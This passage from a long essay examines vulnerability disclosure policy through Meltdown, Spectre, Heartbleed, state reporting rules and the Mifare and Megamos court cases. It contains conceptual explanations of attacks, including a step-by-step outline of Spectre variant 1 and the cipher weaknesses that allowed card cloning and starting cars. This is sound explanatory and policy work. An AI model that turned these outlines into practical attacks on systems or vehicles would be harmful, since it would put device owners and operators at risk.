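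That record is reassuring, but it comes from the organisation the companies had bypassed, and probably few of those cases were as large or as tempting as this one. Manion doubted that a secret of this size could survive a long embargo, whoever was told, and pointed out that public information had begun to appear in November. The DNS case supports him a little. It involved far more vendors and ended after fourteen weeks without an early leak, so the length of the embargo and the visibility of the repair may matter more than the number of people who know, though two cases are too few to settle the question.

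The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. Google's researchers found the flaws and set the timetable, and Google also sells cloud computing. By 3 January the three largest providers had been preparing for months, while their smaller competitors had not prepared at all. Large companies write operating systems and employ kernel programmers, so any rule of telling those who can help will favour them, even if nobody intends it. Nathan Goulding of Packet said his company had been playing catch-up because it was not in the select group.

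Manion proposed that disclosure follow the supply chain, starting with chip makers, then makers of operating systems and virtualisation software, and then, in rare cases, large service providers and those who protect critical infrastructure. He accepted that a coordinator will nearly always miss someone, and that some vendors have policies against long embargoes. A coordinator may decide to tell those vendors late. Manion gave the example of KRACK, a Wi-Fi flaw of 2017, whose finder told OpenBSD, another free operating system, early. OpenBSD released its fix well before the others, and the finder said he would notify it closer to publication in future. Manion thought similar concerns might have played a part with Meltdown.

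A few computer architects wanted much more secrecy. On the blog of SIGARCH, a professional association in their field, they argued that where no fix is apparent, as with Spectre, nobody should publish anything unless the attack appears in the wild. This would spare users a warning they can do little about, but it would require Horn, Fogh, the Graz group, Cyberus and anyone else who read Fogh's post to keep quiet indefinitely.

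### Heartbleed and the FIRST guidelines

The same dispute had arisen in 2014 over Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open source library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the web. Anyone could send a vulnerable server a short malformed message and receive up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, as often as they liked. Neel Mehta of Google reported the flaw to the OpenSSL project on 1 April. Google repaired its servers before the announcement, as did Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other sites. Yahoo, Amazon's cloud business and nearly everyone else had no warning.

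OpenSSL meant to publish on 9 April. On 7 April Finland's national cyber security centre reported that a Finnish company, Codenomicon, had found the same flaw. OpenSSL decided that a second discovery made a leak more likely and published that day. Within about a day, researchers could extract Yahoo users' passwords from its servers. An attacker took about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency before the agency closed its website.

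Heartbleed's embargo lasted six days, against 216 for Meltdown and Spectre, and OpenSSL ended it when a second finder appeared. It was about as unfair to those who weren't told, and the harm to them was easier to see. The fix was only a few lines long, so even one day's notice would have helped Yahoo. But hundreds of thousands of websites were vulnerable, and nobody could have briefed them all in secret. Someone had to choose whom to tell, and the choice seems to have depended largely on personal contacts.

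The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, tried to replace such improvisation with a procedure. Manion co-chaired the group that wrote its guidelines for cases with many parties, which came out in June 2017, the same month Intel received Horn's report. Under the guidelines, vendors should find out in advance whose components they use and who uses theirs, so they have a list of contacts before an emergency. During a case, the parties should agree on a timetable, tell each other when it changes, and aim to release their fixes together. They should bring in a coordinator when there are too many vendors for the finder to handle or when the finder cannot reach them. They should also have a plan ready in case the news gets out early.

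The guidelines do not specify how large the group should be, which was the question in dispute. They do suggest that the companies could have brought in a coordinator, which nobody did, and planned for a leak in advance instead of working out their response overnight. When the House committee asked Intel which best practices it had followed, Intel listed FIRST's system for scoring the severity of flaws but not its guidelines for cases like this one.

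### Telling governments

Members of Congress were angry that "a handful of Chinese customers" had heard about the flaws before the United States government, as the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) put it in a February letter to companies. The committee asked whether a foreign government could have exploited the flaws. At the July hearing, Thune, the committee's chairman, said these customers included Huawei and that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication. MeriTalk (2018) reports Kim saying that Arm had also contacted the government before publication, while Nextgov reports her explaining why Arm did not tell officials when it told its customers. Both reports could be true if Arm told the government late in the embargo.

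Intel said it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January but that the leak came first. Google believed the vendors should decide whether to brief governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*.

A government that knows early can protect its own computers and prepare accurate advice for hospitals and power companies. Vendors told Manion that, besides the risk of leaks, they kept quiet because governments are their customers and regulators, and a company that sells everywhere has trouble explaining why it told one government and not another. Manion suggested that vendors could choose the governments they trust to keep the secret and use it only for defence. Microsoft already ran a programme that gave selected governments five days' notice of vulnerability disclosures. Meltdown and Spectre were due to be disclosed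 on 9 January, so that notice would have come on 4 January, a day after they became public.

Thune told reporters that he would prefer a solution without legislation, and companies changed their behaviour somewhat. Several told the US government about new Spectre variants more than a month before the variants became public in May 2018. China and the European Union have since required reporting by law.

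China's rule came first, in regulations on security flaws in network products that three government agencies issued in July 2021 and that took effect on 1 September. A company that supplies hardware or software in China must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not a patch exists or anyone has used the flaw. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could do and how widely it applies. People who find flaws generally may not publish them before the vendor has a patch, and may not pass unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor.

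The ministry soon showed that it expected to hear about serious flaws. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging library, and reported it to the library's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation, as the norms of coordinated disclosure call for. In December the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

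The European duty is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report when they learn that an attacker is actively exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally shares them with its counterparts in other member states, but it may delay this on security grounds. Meltdown and Spectre would not have triggered this duty during the embargo, since Intel knew of no attacks that used them.

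Critics object that a government which collects reports of unpatched flaws builds up a store of usable ones, which its intelligence services may want to use and a thief could steal all at once. About 50 security specialists made this case against a draft of the European law in an open letter in October 2023. They asked lawmakers to ban the use of reports for surveillance or attack, and to require a report only after a fix was available. A well-known precedent for such a theft is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency kept for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread worldwide a month later.

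The evidence on China's rule is more circumstantial. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state-backed groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the reporting duty had probably contributed. In 2023, researchers writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced how vulnerability reports could travel from the ministry to bodies connected with China's intelligence service. Neither source shows that a specific flaw reported under the rule was used in an attack.

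Defenders of the European duty reply that it covers only flaws that attackers already have, so a report gives away less, and that other possible victims urgently need the warning. The most detailed report is also not due until a fix or mitigation exists. This answers much of the objection, but a flaw that one criminal group is exploiting is still a secret from the others, and proof that it works in practice makes it more valuable to steal. The duty is also too new for anyone to judge how well the platform protects the reports it holds.

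The reply doesn't apply to China's rule, which also covers flaws that no attacker has found. The rule also changes the decision Intel faced in 2017. If a chip maker now gives a Chinese computer manufacturer advance notice of a flaw in its machines, the manufacturer must tell the state within two days. If the chip maker waits until publication, the manufacturer's customers worldwide get their fix late.

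## Why Spectre could be reduced but not removed

When Meltdown and Spectre were disclosed in January 2018, only Meltdown had a fix that almost everyone trusted. Chip makers and programmers have been adding defences against Spectre ever since, and in September 2026 researchers published another way around them. Both attacks exploit the way processors save time by running instructions before it is certain that they should run. Meltdown also depends on a mistake that chip designers can correct, but Spectre needs little more than this early execution.

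### Guessing ahead

A processor works much faster than its main memory, and a value it requests from there may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. It avoids some of the waiting with a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. It avoids more by guessing what a program will do next. Suppose a program has to take one of two paths, and the choice depends on a value that hasn't arrived yet. The processor predicts the likelier path from what happened before, saves a copy of its working state, and continues along that path. Engineers call this speculative execution. If the guess was right, the processor keeps the work and has avoided the wait. If it was wrong, it goes back to the saved state and takes the other path.

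A processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, and a later read of that data is measurably faster. Anyone who can time the read learns what the processor fetched while guessing. This is a side channel, like the error messages in the SAD DNS attack. Designers had assumed for decades that wrong guesses did not affect security, because the program never receives the discarded results.

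### How Spectre gets past a correct check

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains the attack with two lines of code like those an operating system or an encryption library might contain. The program holds a list, and an outsider supplies the position of the item to read. The first line checks that the position lies within the list. The second reads the item and uses its value to pick an entry in a larger table. The code is correct, since it refuses any position outside the list.

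1. The attacker calls the code repeatedly with valid positions, so the processor learns that the check usually passes.
2. He pushes the length of the list out of the cache, for instance by reading a large amount of unrelated data. The processor will now have to fetch the length from main memory.
3. He supplies a position far beyond the end of the list, chosen so that it lands on a secret byte elsewhere in the program's memory, such as one letter of a password.
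4. The processor can't finish the check until the length arrives. It guesses that the check will pass, reads the secret byte, and uses it to pick a table entry. If the byte is 84, the code for a capital T, it brings entry 84 into the cache.
5. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards everything it did after the guess, but entry 84 stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 possible entries. Entry 84 is faster than the others, so the letter is T.

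A simple Spectre program read about 10 kilobytes of memory a second on a Surface tablet. Another version, written in JavaScript, read private memory from the Chrome process that ran it. The tablet's processor could run nearly 200 instructions past a check before detecting that it had guessed wrong, which is ample for an attack.

Spectre is hard to repair because every part worked as intended. The programmer wrote the check, and the secret belonged to the program that read it, so the read broke no permission rule that the processor could enforce. Kocher and colleagues expected that hiding the traces in the cache would not be enough, because virtually any observable effect of a wrong guess would leak something, including how long the processor's multiplying circuit stays busy. They called all software and microcode countermeasures stop-gaps until chip designs changed.

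The same paper describes a second form of the attack, usually called variant 2 (the list example is variant 1). Some instructions jump to an address that the program works out as it runs, and the processor predicts that address from earlier jumps. An attacker can train the predictor with jumps in their own program. The victim's program then briefly jumps to a fragment of its own code that the attacker chose and that happens to leak data.

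Meltdown does not rely on the victim's code in this way. The attacker's program tries to read a byte of the operating system's protected memory. Vulnerable Intel chips block the read, but only after the next few instructions have used the byte and left a trace in the cache. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) describe this in *Meltdown* as a race between fetching data and checking permission. Their attack read up to 503 kilobytes a second, with 0.02% of the bytes wrong. They could not make it work on AMD or Arm chips, but said a faster version might.

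Meltdown worked because the processor enforced its memory-access rule too late. A chip that enforces the rule in time is safe from Meltdown and still guesses as much as before. No equivalent rule would stop Spectre. A processor that never guesses would stop it, but would be far too slow to sell.

### What the repairs block and what they cost

The best measurements of how much the defences slow computers down come from Behrens's 2022 MIT doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*. He switched off the defences one after another on eight Intel and AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. His workloads included LEBench, which calls the operating system constantly; Octane 2, which runs JavaScript in Firefox; and one from the PARSEC suite, which does long calculations inside a single program.

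Linux adopted KAISER as **kernel page-table isolation**, and Windows and Apple's systems have their own versions. Operating systems used to keep their own memory in every program's address map and rely on the processor to guard it. The repair removes almost all of that memory from the map while an ordinary program runs, so Meltdown has no address through which to read it. *Fallout* (2019), a paper on a later attack, reports a consensus in universities and industry that this works if programmers implement it correctly. A few kilobytes have to stay in the map because of how Intel-compatible chips work, and the repair does nothing against Spectre.

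The computer now has to switch maps whenever a program calls the operating system, so programs that call it often slow down the most. Early reports of the slowdown were alarming, but in late 2018 *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) cited work that found it almost negligible on processors able to keep track of both maps at once. On the older Intel chips that Behrens tested, the default defences together slowed LEBench by more than 30%, and page-table isolation was one of the few that contributed noticeably.

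Google engineers devised **Retpoline** to counter variant 2. It replaces each computed jump with a short sequence that ends in a return instruction. Processors predict returns from a separate list, and the sequence puts a harmless address at the top of it, so a wrong prediction leads into an idle loop. Developers have to recompile a program to protect it, which is a problem for old software that nobody maintains. Retpoline does not protect against variant 1, and it depends on the processor predicting returns as expected, an assumption that failed in 2022. Google said in January 2018 that it had protected its cloud this way with almost no loss of speed, but this claim covered only its own programs.

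**Microcode** is low-level code inside the processor that the manufacturer can update. Intel and AMD used it to add commands that the chips lacked when sold, such as a barrier that makes the processor discard its predictions when it switches from one program to another. Microcode can't make a processor predict safely, and Intel's first update for variant 2 made some computers restart unexpectedly. In late January 2018, Microsoft released a Windows update to disable it. That April, Intel listed several older processor families that would get no update. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) described an attack that worked because faulty microcode in recent Intel chips let some predictions survive the barrier.

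Some microcode defences slow the processor much more than others. Another Spectre attack, published in 2018, exploits a shortcut that lets the processor read a memory location before it has finished earlier writes. One microcode defence turns off this shortcut, but it slows programs so much that Linux leaves the defence off for most of them. Linux used to turn it on for certain programs that restrict themselves, including Firefox, but stopped in January 2022.

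Browsers used to run code from several websites in one process (a running program with its own memory) and relied on checks in the JavaScript engine to keep the sites apart. Spectre can get past such checks. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), a paper by Google engineers, concluded that code in a shared process could be made to read all of that process's memory, and that browsers should stop trying to keep secrets there. Chrome now gives each site its own process, a design called site isolation, so a malicious page finds mostly its own data. Google reported that this uses 10 to 13% more memory. Pages that share a process can still attack each other. Researchers showed this in 2021 with an attack called Spook.js, which exploited Chrome's practice of putting different subdomains of one site in the same process.

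Browsers have also added defences to the JavaScript engine itself. Firefox adds an instruction before each read from a list, so that an out-of-range position becomes zero even during a wrong guess. Each instruction takes almost no time, but a benchmark performs many millions of reads, so the delays add up. On the Octane 2 benchmark, Behrens measured a slowdown of 15 to 25% from all defences together, about half of it from those against variant 1.

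**Redesigned chips** came next, with Intel announcing in March 2018 that processors due later that year would include changes against Meltdown and variant 2. Later models added more. The 30% slowdown on LEBench fell to under 3% on the newest chips tested in the thesis, mainly because they no longer needed the software defences that slowed processors most. The slowdown on Octane 2 hardly changed. According to *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021), this is because manufacturers do not plan to stop Spectre completely in hardware, as speculation is fundamental to how modern processors work.

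Programmers therefore still have to protect against Variant 1 by hand. In Linux, they search for code like the two-line example and add a protective instruction. This had no measurable effect on LEBench, but only because they add the instruction in so few places. A compiler could add it after every check in every program, but Kocher and colleagues warned that this would severely degrade performance. The manual search also misses some vulnerable code. The 2021 paper describes code that leaks data without containing a list or a range check. Existing kernel defences would not cover such code, and few programmers would think to protect it.

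The defences slow some programs much more than others. The PARSEC calculations usually ran within half a percent of their unprotected speed because they rarely cross from one protected area to another. Cloud companies are affected most because they run strangers' programs side by side. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, argued that complete protection for them would require emptying several internal buffers very frequently and pausing neighbouring processor cores, which would cause an unacceptable slowdown in realistic use.

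### Eight years of variants

An ordinary report describes one mistake in one product and is of little use to an attacker after the patch, but the Spectre paper described a method that could be applied elsewhere. It suggested return instructions and interrupts (the brief pauses in which a processor handles a timer or a network card), among other places, and researchers have since found ways to use both. The table lists five later attacks, three related to Spectre and two closer to Meltdown. The third column gives the approximate time between the first report to a manufacturer and publication.

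| Attack | Published | Time kept private | Earlier defence it got past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | 7 months | Page-table isolation |
| Retbleed | July 2022 | 5 months | Retpoline |
| Downfall | August 2023 | 11 months | Intel chips redesigned against Meltdown |
| Branch Privilege Injection | May 2025 | 8 months | Hardware separation of predictions on Intel |
| TONTOU | August 2026 | 6 months | Clearing of predictions on AMD and Intel |

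A team at KU Leuven reported Foreshadow to Intel on 3 January 2018, the day Meltdown became public, and a second team reported it independently three weeks later. Each entry in an address map is marked to show whether its data is in memory. During speculative execution, some Intel chips ignored this mark and read whatever the fastest cache held at the entry's address. Page-table isolation removes entries, so it did not stop an attack that used entries already marked as absent. Operating systems could avoid the problem with almost no loss of speed by changing what they wrote in those entries. Cloud hosts had to empty the cache each time they handed the processor to a customer, which slowed them down more.

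Downfall also exploited a fault in particular chips. Intel processors have an instruction that gathers scattered data from memory, and during a wrong guess it could pass on data left behind by another program. The vulnerable models included some with built-in protection against Meltdown. Intel issued a microcode update that it said could slow some workloads by up to 50%, though most programs seldom use the instruction.

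Retbleed did more damage to the existing defences. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that an attacker could make both Intel and AMD chips treat a return like any other computed jump. This undermined retpoline, a defence that replaced all those jumps with returns. The researchers measured slowdowns of 14% from the AMD patch and 39% from the Intel one. Six months earlier, Behrens had been optimistic because every attack after the first few had either been blocked with little slowdown or quickly received a hardware fix. He noted that his view assumed this pattern would continue.

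*TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, recounts how one defence led to the next in AMD's repair for Retbleed. AMD sent every return in the kernel through a single instruction and cleaned the prediction for that instruction whenever a program entered the kernel. In 2023, an attack called Inception got around this by corrupting the list of return addresses. AMD then added a step called saferet, which puts a safe address on the list immediately before each return, but the TONTOU attack defeats it.

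Trujillo and Yan noticed that a defence of this kind always leaves a gap between cleaning a prediction and using it. With saferet, the gap is two instructions long and lasts tens of nanoseconds. An ordinary program can set a timer to trigger an interrupt within the gap, and the code that handles the interrupt spoils the prediction again. On an AMD Zen 2 processor with current defences, the attack read 5.47 bytes a second. In five of ten attempts, it found the file that holds the administrator's scrambled password, taking about 18 minutes.

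Intel's chips went through a similar sequence. Newer models keep predictions made in ordinary programs away from the kernel. In 2022, researchers showed that an attacker could still influence which of its own predictions the kernel used, and Intel added ways to clear or isolate the history that determines this. Branch Privilege Injection, also from ETH Zurich, found that the processor records predictions with a short delay. If a program enters the kernel at the right moment, the processor labels the program's prediction as the kernel's. Intel's microcode fix slowed one recent chip by up to 2.7%. The same month, *Training Solo*, from the VUSec research group in Amsterdam, argued that even perfect separation would not stop these attacks, because an attacker can make the kernel train its own predictions.

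VUSec also developed the most recent attack, Branch Target Reuse, which Kovacs (2026) reported on 29 September in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*. Some software generates machine code as it runs, then deletes it and puts new code in the same place, while the processor still holds predictions for the old code. According to Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory*, the researchers used these outdated predictions to read the administrator's scrambled password on Intel machines running Linux, at about 8 bytes a second. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives a speed of over 5 kilobytes a second but also repeats a description of the attack as slow, so the lower figure is more likely. Linux now clears the predictions when it reuses such memory.

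These embargoes ran well past the 90 days that Project Zero allows for software, and Project Zero still makes an exception for hardware. The embargoes allowed time for repairs, and even the worst of these attacks came with a patch or an update that blocked it, usually on publication day. But no embargo could cover the next variant, which another group might already be looking for with the same published method.

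The manufacturers also disagree about what counts as a flaw that needs fixing. Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel about TONTOU on 5 February 2026, Linux developers in March and Arm in April. According to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, AMD worked with the researchers to warn cloud companies and released a patch. Intel confirmed the behaviour and paid the researchers a bonus. But Intel's customer notice, *TONTOU* (2026), says that existing guidance already covers such attacks and that the company plans no further guidance. Trujillo and Yan reply that the guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that the default defences in Linux don't stop the technique. Arm said it does not actively protect against leaks of this type. The finder and the vendor can usually agree on when a single bug has been fixed, but a vendor can accept everything in a report about Spectre and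 still decide that the remaining risk is tolerable.

### Publishing without a full repair

The argument for silence is stronger here than it was for the DNS flaw. The defences had some drawbacks for everyone who installed them, and the danger they averted is hard to see. No well-documented theft of data by Meltdown or Spectre has come to light in more than eight years. The closest case was in early 2021, when the security researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. The exploits seemed to come from a commercial toolkit for security testers. Intel says in its notice that it has seen no real-world attack using TONTOU on its processors, but that statement covers only that technique.

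This record is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacks leave nothing in ordinary system logs, so a careful spy might never be noticed. Most computers that run strangers' code had defences within weeks, and the attacks may be rare because the defences work. Criminals also have easier methods, since someone who can already run a program on a victim's computer often has no need to read its memory a few bytes at a time.

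Engineers' choices suggest that they rate the danger as moderate. Hyperthreading lets one processor core run two programs at once, and Linux leaves it on by default, even on chips where a complete defence against a later group of leaks would require turning it off. Engineers could make that choice, and revise it, because the attacks were public. For the same reason, a laboratory that runs only its own calculations can decide to switch the defences off, and a cloud company can decide to keep different customers on different cores.

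Secrecy could hardly have lasted anyway, because by the end of 2017 other researchers were close to discovering Meltdown. A small group under a confidentiality agreement could prepare page-table isolation, but the other defences needed many more people. Thousands of developers had to recompile their software, browser makers had to reorganise their products, and kernel programmers had to learn to recognise vulnerable code. Spectre still has no full repair, so an embargo that waited for one would still be in force.

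The other main argument for publication is that it changed how companies design chips. Intel's redesigned processors removed most of the slowdown caused by the Meltdown defences. *CCX* (2026), a paper on protected computing with Arm chips, notes that Arm's newest secure platform makes two protections against speculative attacks mandatory, but also that most hardware countermeasures have proved insufficient over time. Intel would presumably have changed its designs anyway. Publication mattered more for everyone Intel and its partners had not told, including university researchers, who found most of the later variants and proposed many of the defences.

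Its effect on Spectre itself is less impressive. Randal (2023) found in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that researchers had proposed better and faster defences, but that the industry mostly kept using the old ones, which slow chips down a lot and protect little. She expected each generation of chips to carry more of these old defences and remain vulnerable.

Some newer chip manufacturers have not learned from the older ones. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers from CISPA, a German security institute, and KU Leuven tested RISC-V processors from two manufacturers and found them vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. RISC-V is an open design standard that many companies use. The researchers read Linux kernel memory on one model at 338 bytes a second. The software defences written for Intel and Arm don't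 transfer directly, so much of the past eight years' work has to be redone for these chips.

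## Travel cards and car keys: flaws in chips that could not be updated

Intel and AMD could send out new microcode when researchers found another form of Spectre, but the chip in a travel card or car key cannot be updated. Its maker builds the cipher, the procedure that scrambles its messages, into the circuitry, so changing the cipher requires a new chip. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands broke two of these chips, the Mifare Classic in 2008 and Megamos Crypto in 2012. Each time, a company went to court to keep the details secret. A Dutch judge refused the first request, and an English judge granted the second.

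### Why the Mifare Classic was weak

Philips, whose chip business later became NXP, introduced the Mifare Classic chip in 1994. According to NXP figures cited in *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans et al., 2008), about 200 million were in use by 2008, roughly 85% of the contactless smart card market. London's Oyster card used the chip, and so did the OV-chipkaart, which the Netherlands was about to introduce on public transport nationwide. Offices, airports and military bases used it in entry passes.

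A card and a reader that share a secret key can authenticate each other without sending the key. Each sends the other an unpredictable number, and the other replies with a value that it can compute only if it has the key. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the numbers will be different next time.

The Mifare Classic chip had weak encryption. Its 48-bit key had about 281 trillion possible values, few enough for specialised equipment to try them all. Structural faults in the cipher also let an attacker find the key without such a search, and the card's supposedly random numbers were predictable. Garcia and colleagues recovered a key in under a second on an ordinary computer, after one or two exchanges with a genuine reader. An attacker could then copy a card or restore a used card to an earlier balance.

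NXP had kept the design of the cipher secret, and it stayed secret for almost fourteen years. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows the design and rely only on keeping the key secret, since a key is much easier to replace. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hacker conference in Berlin that they had worked out part of the cipher by photographing the chip's layers under a microscope. The Radboud group worked it out by recording how cards and readers responded to each other. They had the whole cipher by 3 March 2008, and by 7 March they had broken it and cloned a card.

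### NXP's attempt to stop the paper

The university told the Dutch government about the flaw on 7 March, two days before it told NXP. Government specialists checked the result on 8 March, and entry procedures at sensitive buildings were tightened that weekend. On 12 March the interior minister informed parliament, and the university warned the public without publishing the cipher or the method of attack. NXP had seen a draft of the university's statement and complained that it revealed too much.

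Telling the government before NXP, the vendor, seems defensible, although NXP was unhappy about it. NXP could not repair the cards that people already carried, but a guard at a ministry could start checking passes more carefully the same day.

The full paper was due at a conference in Spain in October, seven months after the warning. NXP wanted it held back until 2010 and offered to work with the researchers if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. Bart Jacobs, who led the group, refused because the agreement could have stopped him speaking to the press or parliament. The conference accepted the paper in June, and NXP sued.

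NXP argued that publication would help people break into secured systems and travel without paying, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. On 18 July the court in Arnhem refused to block the paper, holding that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. After weighing both sides' interests, it said that publishing scientific studies "carries a lot of weight in a democratic society", according to SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008). The court also rejected NXP's account of who was to blame and attributed the damage to the production and sale of a chip with shortcomings, Silicon Semiconductor reported.

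NXP's complaint about timing was stronger. Its director Fred Rausch said that the paper would appear before the company had time to take extra security measures, according to DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). Seven months' notice is far longer than the 90 days that later became common for software, but short compared with the life of a travel card.

### The Megamos injunction

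An immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting unless the chip in its key is close by, so a thief can't start the car just by joining wires under the dashboard. European law has required immobilisers in new cars since 1995. Verdult (2015) found in *The (in)security of proprietary cryptography* that almost all cars recently sold in Europe relied on one of two secret ciphers, Megamos Crypto or Hitag2. He and his colleagues had published an attack on Hitag2 in 2012.

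Verdult, Garcia and Ege studied the Megamos Crypto chip partly because police officers told them that cars sometimes disappeared and nobody could explain how. The officers strongly suspected devices sold for "car diagnostics". *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2015) lists models from 26 makes that had used the chip, including Fiat, Honda, Porsche and Ferrari.

The chip's key was 96 bits long, but the cipher's internal memory held only 56 bits. An attacker could search the possible contents of that memory, about a trillionth as many as the possible keys. The chip also did not generate its own random numbers. Fixing these flaws would have required a complete redesign.

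Car makers also made mistakes. Some filled a third of the cryptographic key with zeros. Many left the chips unlocked or protected them only with a default code that anyone could look up, so a stranger could alter their contents. The researchers recovered the cryptographic keys for several of their own cars and started the engines. With one version of the attack, they did this within 30 minutes. They needed to be close to both the car and the car key, as a parking attendant or car rental employee would be.

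The researchers notified the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper at the USENIX Security conference in Washington. Volkswagen and the French defence group Thales, which had developed the algorithm, asked the High Court in London to stop them from publishing it. The companies objected to the unedited paper, and the researchers would not publish an edited one.

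On 25 June 2013, in *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, a temporary order pending a full trial. He accepted that academic freedom had high value but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. Bitdefender (2015) reports his concern "that car crime would be facilitated".

The researchers withdrew the paper and posted a notice online under the same title, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2013). The notice included a digital fingerprint of the text, so that they could later prove what they had written without revealing it now. Verdult still spoke in Washington, but only about the background. The two sides eventually agreed to publication with one sentence removed, and he presented the paper in August 2015.

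The published version still describes the cipher, its weaknesses and three attacks. If removing one sentence made the rest acceptable to publish, either that sentence contained most of the danger or the injunction blocked much more than it needed to.

### Where the two courts differed

Both judges ruled in urgent proceedings, before anyone had tested the evidence at a full trial. They also ruled on different legal claims, which partly explains the different outcomes.

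The London court gave much more weight to how the researchers had obtained the secret. The Radboud group had worked out the Mifare cipher by experimenting with cards and readers, but they got the Megamos cipher from the software of the Tango Programmer, a car-key tool made by another company. Volkswagen argued that the algorithm was confidential and that the tool's makers could not have obtained it honestly. The judge thought this claim was likely enough to succeed at trial to justify an interim order.

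Anyone could buy the tool, which weakens the argument. Its makers might also have learned the algorithm lawfully by taking a chip apart, as Nohl and Plötz had done with the Mifare Classic. There was no trial, so no court established how the makers got the algorithm. If researchers can study only lawfully obtained sources, they will struggle to examine the tools that criminals may be using.

The two cases also differed in who would bear the loss. Forged Dutch tickets would mainly cost the transport companies, which had chosen the card and could replace it. A stolen Audi costs its owner or an insurer, and the owner had no say in the choice of cipher. This is the best argument for the English decision. The Arnhem court attributed the damage to the company that sold the chip. Volkswagen's customers could likewise have blamed the people who sold them their cars, but that would not have prevented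 thefts. Birss considered the likely effects of publication, regardless of who was at fault.

Whether owners could protect themselves received less attention than it deserved. An organisation with Mifare entry passes could post a guard or require a second check. A driver could fit a steering lock, but only after learning that the immobiliser was unreliable. In *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, Verdult and Garcia (2015) recommend protections for knowledgeable owners, such as using a radio reader to lock an unlocked chip. Locking the chip blocks one of the three attacks but leaves the cipher unchanged. Few drivers own such a reader, although a garage could offer the service. While the injunction lasted, anyone who could have locked a chip had no published instructions for doing so.

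The hardest of these questions is **whether criminals already knew**. Nohl and Plötz had announced part of their Mifare work months before the Dutch hearing, so banning one paper would not have kept the subject secret. In the Megamos case, the police suspected that criminals already knew, and the researchers had a commercial tool that contained the algorithm. But someone who knows an algorithm doesn't necessarily know how to break it, and thieves may have had other ways past the immobiliser. The evidence suggests that some criminals could already defeat immobilisers, but it doesn't show that they were using the weaknesses in the paper.

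The Dutch decision seems right to me on these facts, and the English one seems harder to defend, mainly because it restrained the researchers but left the tool on the market.

 The order still protected owners against anyone who would have learned of the attacks only from the paper.

### What happened to the cards and the cars

The Dutch research institute TNO had assessed the OV-chipkaart before the Radboud group broke the chip. It judged that criminals would not profit from forging tickets and advised replacing the cards within two years. The Register (2008) reported the dispute that followed, in which defenders of the card said an attacker would need hours for each one and Nohl said anyone with the cipher could do it in minutes. Nohl was right about the speed, but ticket fraud did not attract organised crime, as TNO had expected. Reviewers at Royal Holloway, University of London, were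 more worried than TNO because a national system offers more to steal than a regional one, and they wanted replacement to start at once.

London was issuing Oyster cards with a stronger chip by early 2010. The Dutch operator began replacing its cards in 2011, so even the delay NXP had requested would have ended by then. Publicity probably sped up the Dutch replacement, since the junior transport minister faced a no-confidence motion over the card and made the operator draw up a replacement plan.

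Building owners were slower to act. *Ciphertext only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (2015) found the Mifare Classic chip still in use at ministries, banks, prisons and nuclear power stations, seven years after the warning. Many organisations had readers that worked only with the old cipher, so manufacturers sold "hardened" cards that kept the cipher but fixed some related faults. The paper also describes an attack on these cards.

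The same thing happened with a compatible chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. The chip had countermeasures against every known attack that needs only the card. *MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors*, from the security firm Quarkslab, reported a new attack and a hardware backdoor, a hidden way in that the manufacturer had built into the chip and that nobody can remove from cards already in use.

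Verdult and colleagues understood that the car industry had taken measures against the configuration mistakes, but these measures did not change the cipher. No published figures separate thefts that exploited Megamos Crypto from other thefts, before or after August 2015. Such figures would be hard to collect, because the car is missing whether the thief copied its chip or used another electronic method. It is therefore impossible to say whether the injunction prevented any thefts or publication caused any.

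### Options when no update is possible

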